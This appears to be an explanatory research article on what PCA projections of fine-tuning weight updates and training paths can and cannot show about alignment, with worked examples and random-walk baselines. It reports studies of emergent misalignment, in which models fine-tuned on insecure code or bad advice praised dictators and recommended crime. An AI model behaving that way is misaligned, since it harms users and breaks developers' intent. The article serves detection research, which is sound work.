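# What low-dimensional projections of weight changes can and cannot show about alignment

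## Weight updates, projections and the claims drawn from them

A language model is a large mathematical function, and its weights are the numbers in it that training adjusts. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion weights, most of them in matrices that multiply the model's input in successive layers. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen dataset, for instance to make it better at medical questions. The resulting model, which researchers call a fine-tune, has the same matrices with slightly different numbers in them. The weight update is the new weights minus the old ones, written Δθ for the whole model and ΔW for a single matrix.

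Fine-tuning can make a model less safe, and researchers want to see that change in the weights. But a weight update has as many entries as the model has weights, far too many to inspect. So researchers project each update down to two numbers, plot the result, and draw conclusions about alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developers and users intend. How far those conclusions hold depends on what information the projection discarded.

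### Weights, adapters and activations

Full fine-tuning changes every weight. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen et al., 2021) introduced a now-standard method that trains far fewer parameters. It freezes the original matrix W₀ and trains only an addition to it, which must be the product of two thin matrices, ΔW = BA. If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B is d × r and A is r × k, where the rank r is small, such as 1 or 32. A layer that used to compute h = W₀x now computes h = W₀x + BAx. For a square matrix with 5,120 rows, a rank-1 update trains 10,240 parameters, while full fine-tuning trains about 26 million.

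The trained pair of matrices, A and B, is called a LoRA adapter. A starts out random and B starts at zero, so their product, the weight update, is zero when training begins. On GPT-3, Hu and colleagues used rank 4 and adapted only some of the matrices, which cut each checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Researchers can train and store hundreds of adapters that small, which is largely why scatter plots of fine-tunes exist.

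A model's weights stay fixed while it runs. Its activations are the vectors of numbers that each layer computes for each token (a word or piece of a word), and they vary with the prompt, so any statement about how fine-tuning changed them depends on the choice of prompts. Much of model diffing, which LessWrong's *Model Diffing* page describes as isolating and interpreting what changed between two models, works with activations for this reason.

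### Emergent misalignment

Many recent plots of this kind build on the finding of emergent misalignment, which is broad misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow harmful dataset. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with Python code with an undisclosed security hole. The fine-tuned model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, lists praise for dictators and recommendations of crime among these answers.

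According to the news site The Decoder, a control model fine-tuned on the same requests with secure code showed no misalignment. Another control kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for vulnerable code for educational purposes. The broad misalignment largely disappeared there too, although the model had learned to write nearly the same tokens. This second fine-tune is a matched control, meaning that it differs from the original only in the property under test, and it rules out the vulnerable code alone as the cause.

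Betley and colleagues found that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight selected questions, and 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. They had a second model score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the team picked the eight questions afterwards because they produced interesting behaviour, so 6% is the fairer figure for typical questions.

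Other groups have reproduced the effect in large models. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced it in GPT-4o by training on insecure code, and also by training on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance. Training on correct advice about the same subjects did not produce it. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compares four model families, with secure-code fine-tunes as controls. Alignment fell in all four after training on insecure code.

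Results are less consistent in smaller open models. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure and on secure code, with two seeds each (a seed fixes the random choices of a training run, such as the order of the data). Only two models were significantly worse after insecure code on both seeds, and both have more than 200 billion weights. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on the original insecure code and found 3.4% misaligned answers with LoRA and 0.3% with full fine-tuning. In Nadaf's runs on the 14-billion-weight Qwen model, the educational version of the insecure code failed as a control. Fine-tunes on it gave 4.5 to 8.0% misaligned answers, compared with 1.8 to 5.2% for fine-tunes on insecure code.

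Anyone who plots the weight updates of a small open model and labels some of the points "misaligned" because of their training data should measure the model's behaviour first. Training on that data may not have made the model misaligned, in which case the label is wrong however accurate the projection is.

### From a table of inner products to a picture

Two updates can be compared using their inner product, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. An update's inner product with itself is its squared length. The cosine similarity of two updates is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

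The Gram matrix is the table of all inner products among a set of updates. Its size depends only on the number of updates, so three updates give a 3 × 3 matrix however many weights the model has. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most, needs only this matrix to plot the points.

Take three invented fine-tunes. P and Q learned from insecure code with different seeds, and R learned from secure code.

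| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **P** | 30 | 24 | 6 |
| **Q** | 24 | 30 | 6 |
| **R** | 6 | 6 | 30 |

All three updates have the same length, √30. P and Q have a cosine similarity of 24/30 = 0.8, and each has a cosine of 0.2 with R.

PCA measures spread around the average point, so the table has to be centred. Centring subtracts the row mean and the column mean from each entry, then adds the mean of the whole table. The row means are 20, 20 and 14, and the overall mean is 18. The top-left entry becomes 30 − 20 − 20 + 18 = 8, and the other entries are calculated the same way.

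| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **P** | 8 | 2 | −10 |
| **Q** | 2 | 8 | −10 |
| **R** | −10 | −10 | 20 |

The diagonal adds up to 36, the total squared spread of the three points. The next step is to find the table's eigenvectors, the lists of numbers that it only stretches when it multiplies them. Multiplying (1, 1, −2) gives (30, 30, −60), a stretch by a factor of 30. Multiplying (1, −1, 0) stretches it by a factor of 6. These factors are the squared spread along the first and second components, so the first has an explained variance of 30/36, or 83%, and the second has the other 17%. Scaling each eigenvector so that its squared length equals its stretch factor puts P at (2.2, 1.7), Q at (2.2, −1.7) and R at (−4.5, 0).

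The plot places the two insecure-code models together on the right and the secure-code model alone on the left. This separation does not justify labelling the horizontal axis "misalignment", because the table contains no measurements of behaviour. The numbers could have been the same if R had differed from the others in its learning rate or in the length of its training answers. Two components would account for all the variance among any three models, since any three points lie in a plane. Explained variance also depends on the size of the updates. Doubling the length of R's update without changing its direction raises the first component's share from 83% to 93%, although every cosine stays the same.

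### Three pictures and what people read from them

**The path of one training run.** Li, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*, subtracted the final weights from the weights after each pass through the data, ran PCA on the differences and plotted the run as a series of points. In their image classifiers, two components captured between 40% and 90% of the variation. People usually interpret a bend in such a path as a transition, a moment when the model became something else.

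Work on emergent misalignment uses a similar picture. Turner and colleagues (2025) trained a rank-1 adapter and reported that its vectors rotated suddenly, which they took as a sign of a sharp switch from aligned to misaligned. Their measure is the cosine between two arrows drawn from the adapter vector at a given step, one to the vector five steps earlier and the other to the vector five steps later. A cosine of −1 means the path continues straight, and +1 means it doubles back. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, applied this measure while alternating harmful and safe financial advice. They saw a spike around step 200 of the first phase, none in the later phases, and no consistent link with misaligned answers.

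Bends in a projected path can also have mundane causes. The paths plotted by Li and colleagues bend sharply where the learning rate drops. *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning* describes a 2026 experiment in which a sharp jump came from the smooth saturation of the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities. Even a path of purely random steps can form a regular curve when projected with PCA.

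In a scatter plot of finished fine-tunes, each point is one model, and readers take a cluster to mean that its models share something, such as a skill or a disposition. There is decent evidence that clusters follow tasks. *HiLoRA* (2025) plots the first two components of adapter vectors from five language-inference tasks and shows similar patterns across layers. *A LoRA is Worth a Thousand Pictures* (2024) cites earlier work that found loose clustering by task among 95 fully fine-tuned language models, and extends the idea to 3,360 adapters for image generators in 140 artistic styles. *Adapters as Data* (2026) uses the largest collection, about 65,000 adapters, each trained to reproduce one synthetic face.

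All of these fine-tunes use different training data by design, so the clusters show that the data affects the weights. Inferring a shared disposition from the clusters requires further evidence, because two datasets can change the weights in different ways and produce the same behaviour, or change them in similar ways and produce different behaviour.

**The surface over two directions.** The researcher makes new models by moving an existing model's weights θ along two directions, d₁ and d₂, and computes a score at many points θ + αd₁ + βd₂. The directions may be random, or may lead from the model to two of its fine-tunes. *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) did this for four chat models, scoring each point by the share of 80 harmful prompts that the model failed to refuse. With random directions, the score stayed flat near the centre and then jumped almost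 like a step. The paper calls the flat region the "safety basin" and proposes its average depth as an indicator of how well safety would survive fine-tuning. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) contains the same kind of surface for newer models. The flat floor shows robustness only to moves in the plotted directions.

### Variance is not sensitivity

The basic trouble with all three readings fits in one formula. Let b be a score for some behaviour. It has to vary smoothly with the weights, which a percentage from a judge does not, so Nadaf uses a margin: how much more probability the model gives to a misaligned answer than to an aligned one, on a log scale. For a small update,

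b(θ + Δθ) − b(θ) ≈ g·Δθ + ½ ΔθᵀHΔθ.

The gradient g lists how fast the behaviour b changes as each weight changes. The Hessian H describes the curvature of b, which is how those rates change as the weights move. An update changes b only to the extent that it moves the weights along directions where g or H is large.

Suppose b rises by 5 for each unit moved along a direction v and doesn't change with movement along a perpendicular direction u. An update that moves 10 units along u and 1 along v raises b by 5, but v accounts for only about 1% of the update's squared length. If a collection of fine-tunes varies in these proportions, PCA will put u on the horizontal axis and may well leave v out of the plot, because it chooses its axes by variance and doesn't use g or H.

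Safety may be an extreme case. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) assume that the starting model is already optimal at a given safety skill. The term with g then vanishes, because no small step can improve the skill, and the loss of alignment is ½ ΔθᵀFΔθ, where F, the Fisher information matrix, measures how quickly the model's output probabilities shift as its weights change. They argue that F is large in only a few directions. In a model with n weights, a random update has about d/n of its squared length in any given set of d directions. For 100 sensitive directions and 14 billion weights, that's about seven parts in a billion, so a surface plotted over random directions could look flat even if updates along a few sensitive directions would damage alignment.

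Springer and colleagues also prove that, under further conditions, the curvature of the fine-tuning task bends training towards the sensitive directions even when it starts at right angles to them. They acknowledge that perfect optimality is a strong assumption, but they extend the result to weaker ones. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) similarly concludes that damage to refusals depends on how sharp the leading directions are and how far the update moves along them.

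Instead of plotting a projection, Nadaf computed g·Δθ, where g is the gradient of the misalignment margin and Δθ is the weight change. A first training step on insecure code had a cosine of about 0.019 with g, against 0.000003 for a random direction, but ordinary harmless chat scored higher, at 0.023. The finished updates of three misaligned adapters scored five to seven times lower than the insecure-code step. The measure did better within a matched pair. On 69% of 75 groups of test prompts, insecure code pushed the margin towards misalignment harder than the same code with the educational framing. So g at the starting point is usable for comparing datasets when everything else is equal, but it ranks unrelated datasets poorly.

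Projections of activations have the same weakness. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) applies PCA to the drift of activations along seven character traits. Two fine-tunes of a LLaMA model were the same distance along the first component (about 0.49), but one gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time and the other 29.2%.

### Different weights, same function

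Distances between weights can also mislead because many settings of the weights compute the same function. In a two-layer block, W₂σ(W₁x), each row of W₁ and the matching column of W₂ belong to one neuron. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) explains that reordering the neurons, moving rows and columns together, leaves the output unchanged. *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* reports that the feedforward layers of transformers have this symmetry too. Two models trained from scratch can therefore be far apart in weight space and behave alike. This matters much less for fine-tunes of one model, because they start with their neurons in the same order.

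LoRA adds a symmetry that does affect them. Doubling every entry of B and halving every entry of A leaves the product BA unchanged. More generally, for any invertible r × r matrix G, the pair (BG, G⁻¹A) gives the same update as (B, A). A PCA of the raw entries of A and B can therefore separate two adapters that give the same update. Ranking an adapter's r components by importance has the same problem. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) includes a proof that, under stated conditions, deleting one component can change the update by an arbitrarily large amount, depending only on the choice of G.

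The remedy is to work with the product, ΔW = BA. *W2T* (2026) uses the singular value decomposition of ΔW, which splits a matrix into ranked directions and is the same for every equivalent pair, apart from signs and ties. PCA requires only the inner products between updates, not their decompositions. The inner product of two updates B₁A₁ and B₂A₂ equals the trace (the sum of the diagonal) of (B₁ᵀB₂)(A₂A₁ᵀ), where both bracketed matrices are only r × r. Multiplying by each adapter's scaling factor and summing over the model's matrices gives the exact Gram matrix without computing any full ΔW.

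## Reading the path of one training run

PCA can plot the checkpoints from a training run as a path, using the same kind of inner-product table that it uses to plot finished fine-tunes as scattered points. People look for bends in that path. To judge a bend, it helps to compare the path with the one PCA produces when the weights only wander at random, which can be calculated exactly and also bends.

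### From checkpoints to a curve

Li and colleagues run PCA on the differences between the earlier checkpoints and the final weights. They use the two components with the most variance as axes, and compute each checkpoint's coordinates as the inner products of its difference from the final weights with these two directions. They draw the path over contours of the training loss in the same plane and label each axis with the share of the variation it captures.

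Earlier researchers had tried random directions as axes, which works badly. Two random directions in a space of N dimensions have an expected cosine of roughly √(2/(πN)). For a model with 14 billion weights that is about 0.000007, so a random axis catches almost none of the movement. If one axis runs from the start of training to the end and the other is random, the path looks straight however much it really curved. (The filter-normalised surfaces in the same paper do use random directions, but they show the loss around one model and not a path.)

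PCA avoids this problem by fitting the axes to the path, but it will find two high-variance axes for any path, even a random one. Li and colleagues found that two components captured 40% to 90% of the variation in training paths. They concluded that the paths are extremely low-dimensional, and explained this by large, nearly convex regions in the loss. They didn't compare the figure with what a random path would give.

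### What pure noise looks like

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, supplied that comparison. Their random walk starts at zero and adds an independent random step each time:

xₜ = xₜ₋₁ + ξₜ.

The steps average to zero, so the walk has no preferred direction. For convenience, we choose units in which the average squared length of a step is 1.

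The derivation assumes far more dimensions than steps. Independent steps are then almost exactly at right angles to one another, for the same reason that random axes miss a training path. The inner product of two positions therefore just counts the steps they have in common. Positions 2 and 4 share two steps, so their inner product is 2. Four positions give this Gram matrix:

| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ |
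|---|---|---|---|---|
| **x₁** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **x₂** | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **x₃** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| **x₄** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Centring this table and finding its eigenvectors works as it did for the three invented fine-tunes P, Q and R. The table stretches (0.92, 0.38, −0.38, −0.92) by a factor of 1.71 and (1, −1, −1, 1) by a factor of 0.5. The total squared spread is 2.5, so the first component explains 68% of the variance and the second 20%. The coordinates are:

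| Position | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.85 | 0.35 |
| x₂ | 0.35 | −0.35 |
| x₃ | −0.35 | −0.35 |
| x₄ | −0.85 | 0.35 |

The four points form a U, but the step between the second and third positions, at the bottom of the U, was random like all the others. On a plot of real checkpoints, someone would probably label the bottom as if something special had happened there.

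For a long walk, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein write the whole process as SX = R. The rows of X are the positions, the rows of R are the steps, and S is the matrix that subtracts each position from the next one. The Gram matrix is then

XXᵀ = S⁻¹RRᵀS⁻ᵀ.

RRᵀ contains the inner products between steps. In high dimensions it approaches the identity matrix and drops out, so the result depends only on S, and S contains nothing about the data. Over many steps S behaves like a circulant matrix, in which each row is the row above shifted by one place, with the last entry wrapping round to the front. The eigenvectors of any circulant matrix are Fourier modes, which are evenly sampled waves. For the random walk they are cosines, and the kth one goes through k half-cycles between the start of the walk and the end. Its eigenvalue is

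λₖ = 1 / (2[1 − cos(πk/n)]) ≈ n²/(π²k²),

where n is the number of steps. (With n = 4 the exact formula gives the 1.71 and 0.5 found above.) The diagonal of the centred table adds up to (n² − 1)/6, so for large n the explained variance of component k is

ρₖ = 6/(π²k²).

In a high-dimensional random walk, the first component explains 60.8% of the variance and the second explains 15.2%, for a total of 76.0%, which the paper's text rounds to about 80%. Twelve components explain 95% and 66 explain 99%, regardless of how many thousands of steps the walk takes or how many billions of dimensions it has. The 76.0% total falls within the range that Li and colleagues reported for training paths. A plot that captures three quarters of a path's variance in two dimensions is therefore no evidence of structure.

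The same formulas give the shape of the curve. Position t has the coordinate √(2λₖ/n)·cos(πkt/n) on component k, so plotting any two components against each other plots one cosine against another, which gives a Lissajous curve. Since cos 2φ = 2cos²φ − 1, the second component plotted against the first is a parabola that turns halfway through the walk. The third component plotted against the first is an S-shaped curve that turns one third and two thirds of the way through.

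Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein checked these results on a simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, and the curves matched the formulas closely. The steps don't have to follow a bell curve or be equally large in all directions, but they must spread over many more directions than there are steps. The noise in fine-tuning may not do this, particularly for small adapters, so 76% is a good first guess at the null baseline for a real run but not a pass-or-fail threshold.

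The 60.8% figure for a random walk also applies only to centred PCA. *Optimizer-Induced Low-Dimensional Drift and Transverse Dynamics in Transformer Training* (2026) measures 51 checkpoints from the initial weights, without centring, and describes the resulting path as overwhelmingly one-dimensional. Without centring, distance from the starting point counts as variance, and even a random walk has 8/π², or 81%, of its variance in the first component and 9% in the second. Comparing an uncentred 81% with the centred 60.8% could therefore make noise look like structure.

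### Adding drift and a loss minimum

Real training has a direction, because gradients push the weights towards lower loss. The simplest way to model this is to add a constant drift to each random step. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein note that in a long walk with drift, the first component lines up with the drift and the others behave as if there were none.

Even a small drift can make the first component dominate. Suppose each step combines a drift of length m with noise of typical length s. Over n steps, the drift contributes about m²n³/12 to the total squared spread and the noise about s²n²/6. If m is a tenth of s, the drift would be hard to notice in any single step, but after 1,000 steps the first component holds about 93% of the variance and the second only 2.5%. A dominant first component therefore shows that training moved partly in a consistent direction, which is true of nearly any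 run that reduces its loss.

The next refinement places the walk in a bowl-shaped region, like the loss near a minimum. Each step moves the weights a fraction α of the way back to the bottom before adding noise. The walk spreads freely at first. After about 1/(α(2−α)) steps, the inward pull balances the noise, and the walk stays near a sphere of radius 1/√(α(2−α)) step lengths. For α = 0.01, it reaches this balance after roughly 50 steps, about 7 step lengths from the bottom. In high dimensions, the walk practically never returns to the bottom. Once it has settled on the sphere, its variance spreads over many more components and the neat curves disappear.

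Real loss bowls are steep in some directions and shallow in others. Noise moves the weights furthest in the shallow directions, so after enough steps those directions dominate the PCA plot. Because the training loss changes least in those same directions, the leading components of a noisy run near a minimum, which capture the most variance, may show mostly movement that barely affects the loss.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein then compared these models with real training. They trained a linear classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. They also trained ResNet-50-v2, an image network with about 25 million weights, for 150,000 steps on the much larger ImageNet collection. They recorded the weights at every step for stretches of 1,500 steps at the beginning, middle and end. PCA on 25 million weights was infeasible for them, so they first projected ResNet's weights onto 30,000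 random dimensions.

The linear classifier's variances resembled those of a random walk in a bowl, and ResNet's resembled those of a random walk with a large drift. In the middle of training, ResNet's projected paths looked almost identical to those of a simulated random walk, except that the ends of the parabola turned slightly outward. Yet ResNet was learning to classify images, and it reached 71% accuracy on images outside its training set. The plot therefore looks much the same whether a network is learning or its weights are wandering at random.

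The learning-rate schedule affects the picture too. Over all of training, both models' paths resembled a random walk with exponentially shrinking steps. The forum post *The purposeful drunkard* adds that walks with momentum or changing step sizes give differently shaped "pretty pictures". It says these may help identify the kind of random process but are poor evidence of large-scale structure.

### Turning points without transitions

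The U is hard to get rid of because PCA makes the coordinates uncorrelated with each other. If the first coordinate rises steadily through training, the second can't follow the same trend. On a smooth path, the simplest remaining pattern is for the second coordinate to go one way and come back.

This happens with any data that changes slowly, whether or not a random walk produced it. Neuroscientists have run into the problem in recordings of brain activity, as Shinn described in *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023). In *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (2023), Dyer and Kording explain that smooth signals shifted in time relative to one another produce oscillating components even though nothing in the data oscillates. They add that very different datasets can have similar components, so a component's shape is a poor guide to where it came from.

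*Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* has a small worked example that carries over to weights. Suppose every neuron follows the same bell-shaped signal z(t), with neuron i scaled by aᵢ and shifted in time by a small amount τᵢ. Then

yᵢ(t) = aᵢz(t + τᵢ) ≈ aᵢz(t) + aᵢτᵢz′(t).

When neurons all carry the same signal, z(t), at slightly different delays, PCA finds an extra component that follows the signal's rate of change, z′(t). The same thing happens if weights all make the same smooth move during fine-tuning, some slightly earlier than others. The path bulges sideways where the move is fastest. This bend marks a time of rapid change, but it doesn't show that the model began to change in a new direction.

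Some bends are meaningful, and Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) give a good example of how to identify them in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*. They trained small transformers, with 2.65 million weights, to predict numbers from examples in the prompt. The examples in each prompt followed a hidden linear rule drawn from a fixed set of M rules. A model can solve this task with a general method that works for any linear rule (ridge regression), or it can memorise the M rules. For intermediate values of M, the models approached the general method first and later moved to memorising.

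Carroll and colleagues ran PCA on the models' outputs instead of their weights. They gave every checkpoint the same 512 sequences, collected its 16 predictions on each, and treated the resulting 8,192 numbers as one point. They fitted a single PCA to all the models so that their paths shared the same axes. The first two components explained 27.5% of the variance. In the plot, models with intermediate M moved towards ridge regression and then away from it.

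The paper warns that such turns are "not *necessarily* caused by meaningful signals in the data", citing both Shinn and the random-walk result. The team treated its own turns as meaningful only because a separate measurement supported them. The loss on new sequences with rules from outside the fixed set fell while a model was using the general method and rose again as it memorised. This loss was lowest when the second component turned, at step 2,570 for the model with 16 rules and step 14,700 for the one with 128. All the models had the same checkpoint schedule, so the schedule alone can't explain turns at such different times.

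The checkpoint schedule does affect the result, though. Carroll and colleagues saved some checkpoints at equal intervals and others at logarithmic intervals, which are dense early in training. PCA on only the equally spaced checkpoints gave a noticeably different result. Saving checkpoints more often during an interesting phase gives that phase more weight in the PCA.

A plot can also show no trace of a change in behaviour. In the transformer with the "overwhelmingly one-dimensional" path, accuracy on an out-of-distribution test repeatedly rose and fell, between 0.40 and 0.78 with one seed and between 0.20 and 0.67 with another. Meanwhile, the language-modelling loss fell steadily and the weights kept moving along nearly a single line.

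### The rotation of a rank-1 adapter

The best-known claim of this kind in work on emergent misalignment is the sudden rotation that Turner and colleagues reported in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Their rank-1 adapter has only two vectors per matrix, so they could follow one directly, without PCA or any other projection.

Their measure, the local cosine, compares the arrows from the adapter vector vₜ at step t to the vectors five steps later and five steps earlier:

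c(t) = cos(vₜ₊₅ − vₜ, vₜ₋₅ − vₜ).

It is −1 on a straight path and 0 at a right-angled corner, so a spike in c looks like a sharp turn.

But noise produces a spike as well. Use the walk with drift again, with a drift of length m and noise of typical length s in each step. Over five steps the forward arrow has a drift of length 5m plus noise with a squared length of 5s². The backward arrow has the same drift with the opposite sign, plus noise from five other steps. In high dimensions the two lots of noise are nearly at right angles to each other and to the drift, so the inner product of the arrows is about −25m². Each arrow has a squared length of about 25m² + 5s². Dividing gives

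c ≈ −25m²/(25m² + 5s²) = −5m²/(5m² + s²).

When the drift is as large as the noise, c is −0.83. If the drift falls to a fifth of the noise, c rises to −0.17. On a plot this would look like a large rotation, even though the drift has only weakened and its direction has not changed.

This could easily happen during fine-tuning. As the model fits its training data, the average gradient shrinks, but each small batch still pulls the weights somewhat differently. Even if c rises above zero, training hasn't necessarily changed direction. For a random walk that has settled in a bowl, c is (1 − (1−α)⁵)/2, or 0.20 when α = 0.1, because the walk tends to return after moving away from the minimum.

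Varying the window helps distinguish a real corner from noise. Replacing 5 with a window of h steps gives −hm²/(hm² + s²), which approaches −1 as h grows because drift accumulates faster than noise. A real corner would keep the value away from −1 even as the window grows.

| Path | c with 5 steps | c with 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Straight, drift equal to noise | −0.83 | −0.98 |
| Straight, drift a fifth of noise | −0.17 | −0.67 |
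| Noise only | 0 | 0 |
| At a right-angled corner, no noise | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows show that the cosine alone can't distinguish a corner from a random walk. The distance the path covers does distinguish them, because under pure noise 50 steps take the weights only about three times as far as 5 steps do, compared with ten times as far on each side of a real corner.

### Testing the signal with alternating data

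Rao and colleagues tested whether the rotation accompanies misalignment. They wrote safe answers to match a dataset of risky financial advice, making 6,000 pairs. They then trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the risky answers, the safe answers and the risky answers again, for about 700 steps each. Other runs used the reverse order. They trained both a single rank-1 adapter and a larger set-up with rank-32 adapters throughout the model. Every 25 steps, they sampled 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions and had GPT-4o-mini judge them.

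The local cosine did not reliably jump when a model became misaligned. It spiked once, around step 200 of the first phase, and that spike didn't match the misalignment scores. It also had many smaller peaks and troughs in every phase, which grew larger in later phases whether the model was becoming more aligned or less. The only clear spike in the size of the gradient was also around step 200, and Rao and colleagues call it spurious. The gradient spike came from the rank-32 set-up and the cosine spike from the rank-1 adapter, so the cause may be something the two set-ups have in common, such as the order of the training data.

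Their most useful finding came from a mistake in their own data, where the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Training on these safe answers realigned the misaligned model within 40 examples, and it stayed aligned through a second round of risky advice, so the change seemed lasting. After the team noticed the difference and shortened the safe answers to a similar length, risky advice could make the model misaligned again.

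Answer length also differed between the datasets and could explain the result by itself, which makes it a confound. It would affect a plot of the weights too. A switch from short risky answers to long safe ones may well produce a corner in the path, and part of that corner would come from the model learning to write more. Controls for a path plot must therefore have answers of the same length as well as the same questions.

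Length doesn't explain every difference in misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt found that their models' coherent prose answers averaged about 111 words after LoRA training on insecure code, 95 after full fine-tuning on the same data and 126 after full fine-tuning on secure code. The LoRA group was the most misaligned, but its answers were neither the longest nor the shortest. These figures describe the models' outputs, whereas Rao and colleagues found a problem in their model's training data, so a study should check both.

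The failed replication counts less against the original claim than it might seem. Rao and colleagues used one model and show these results for one dataset, without repeating them over several seeds. They also compared the cosine from the rank-1 run with misalignment scores from the rank-32 set-up, which had a different learning rate. A mismatch in timing between two separate runs is weak evidence about whether the two events coincide within one run. Scores taken every 25 steps are also too far apart to date a jump that lasts only a few steps.

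The missing spikes in the later phases are also ambiguous. Before the length correction, the model stayed aligned through its second round of risky advice. If the cosine plots come from those runs, Turner and colleagues would expect no spike in the third phase, because no misalignment occurred. The experiment does show that the local cosine rises and falls a good deal for other reasons, so it shouldn't be used to detect misalignment without a behavioural measurement from the same run. This doesn't affect the separate finding that different misaligned fine-tunes share a direction in their activations.

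### Checks before calling a bend a transition

The easiest check is to plot a null baseline, a random walk with the same step lengths, next to the real path. The step lengths are the distances ℓᵢ between neighbouring checkpoints. The inner product of the walk's positions t and u is the sum of ℓᵢ² over the steps they share, so there is no need to simulate billions of weights. Computing the table of inner products, centring it and finding its eigenvectors takes about a second on a laptop. Keeping the steps in their original order preserves the effect of the learning-rate schedule, so a bend that also appears in the baseline needs no further explanation.

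*Progressive Cramming* (2026), a paper on token compression, used a similar baseline that shuffles the real step lengths and sends each step in a random direction, which removes any effect of timing as well. The paths for one of the smaller models needed only 13.1 components to reach 99% of the variance. However, the smaller models' real paths needed 82% to 89% as many components as their shuffled walks, so most of the apparent simplicity came from adding up steps. For the largest model, the real paths needed more components than the random ones.

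A random walk without drift is a weak baseline because nearly all training has some drift. In such a walk of n steps, the squared distance D² from the first checkpoint to the last is about equal to the sum of the squared step lengths, Σℓᵢ². If D² is larger, (D² − Σℓᵢ²)/(n(n−1)) estimates the squared drift per step, m². A random walk with this drift is a fairer baseline. The inner product of its positions t and u is tu·m² + min(t,u)·s², where s² is the average squared step length minus m². If D² is clearly smaller than Σℓᵢ², the path has been turning back on itself, as it would in a bowl-shaped region of the loss.

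Another quick test is to drop some of the later checkpoints and run PCA again. With evenly spaced checkpoints and steady step sizes, a turning point produced by noise falls halfway through whatever stretch is analyzed, so a turn at checkpoint 150 of 300 should move to about 100 when only the first 200 are included. A turn that reflects a real event should stay near the same training step.

Projecting checkpoints from a second seed onto components fitted to the first gives stronger evidence than one run alone. If the two runs were independent random walks, they would share almost no directions, and the second path would project to nearly a single point. If the second path instead follows the same curve and turns at the same place, the axes describe something about the training and not just one run's noise. The same projection also needs a matched control, since two runs may share an axis only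 because both learned to write financial advice. If a run trained on safe advice makes the same turn, the turn is not specific to misalignment.

LoRA complicates this test. B starts at zero, so early in training the update ΔW = BA can only act on the few input directions in the random matrix A. Two runs with different starting values for A can have nearly perpendicular updates even if they are learning the same thing, so a failure to transfer between them is weak evidence that they learned different things. It's better to vary the order of the data first and keep the adapter's initial values fixed.

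Finally, someone has to measure the model's behaviour before and after the bend, in the same run that produced the plot. This requires testing checkpoints saved close together around the bend, and others from stretches without a bend for comparison. With 400 answers per checkpoint and a misalignment rate of 20%, the standard error is at least two percentage points, so the test won't detect small changes between neighbouring checkpoints.

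The choice of score also matters, because a percentage can jump while the model changes smoothly. If the log-odds of a misaligned answer over an aligned one rise at a constant rate from −5 to 5, the probability of the misaligned answer goes from 0.7% to 99.3%, and about three quarters of that rise happens in the middle two fifths of the time. *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning* describes such jumps in LoRA runs where the token embeddings stayed frozen, which ruled out a sudden rearrangement of those embeddings as the cause. A judge that counts only answers below a cut-off can add another artificial jump. Plotting the log-odds next to the percentage shows whether the model's preferences changed abruptly at the bend or had been changing steadily.

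## Comparing a handful of fine-tuned models

A scatter plot of finished fine-tunes may have only three to twenty points, each with millions or billions of coordinates. With so few points in so many dimensions, PCA produces some patterns whatever the models have learned. Any n models lie in a space of at most n − 1 dimensions, which is why two components accounted for all the variance among the invented fine-tunes P, Q and R. Plots with more points are easier to judge if we know what PCA does to unrelated models.

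### What unrelated models look like

Suppose n updates have the same length L and point in unrelated directions. In high dimensions they are almost exactly at right angles to each other, so every pair is about √2·L apart. Points that are all the same distance apart form a regular simplex, which is an equilateral triangle for three points and a regular tetrahedron for four.

Hall, Marron and Neeman (2005), in *Geometric representation of high dimension, low sample size data*, proved that random data approach this shape as the number of dimensions grows and the number of points stays fixed. To demonstrate this, they drew ten sets of three random points. The triangles varied widely in shape in two dimensions, were roughly equilateral in 20, and were nearly identical in 20,000. The proof assumes that the coordinates are close to independent, an assumption that Ahn, Marron and colleagues (2007)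 relaxed in *The high-dimension, low-sample-size geometric representation holds under mild conditions*.

Real adapters can come close to a simplex. *Mostly Reading* (2026) trained 150 LoRA adapters on separate documents and found an average pairwise cosine of 0.0066, with a standard deviation of 0.0012.

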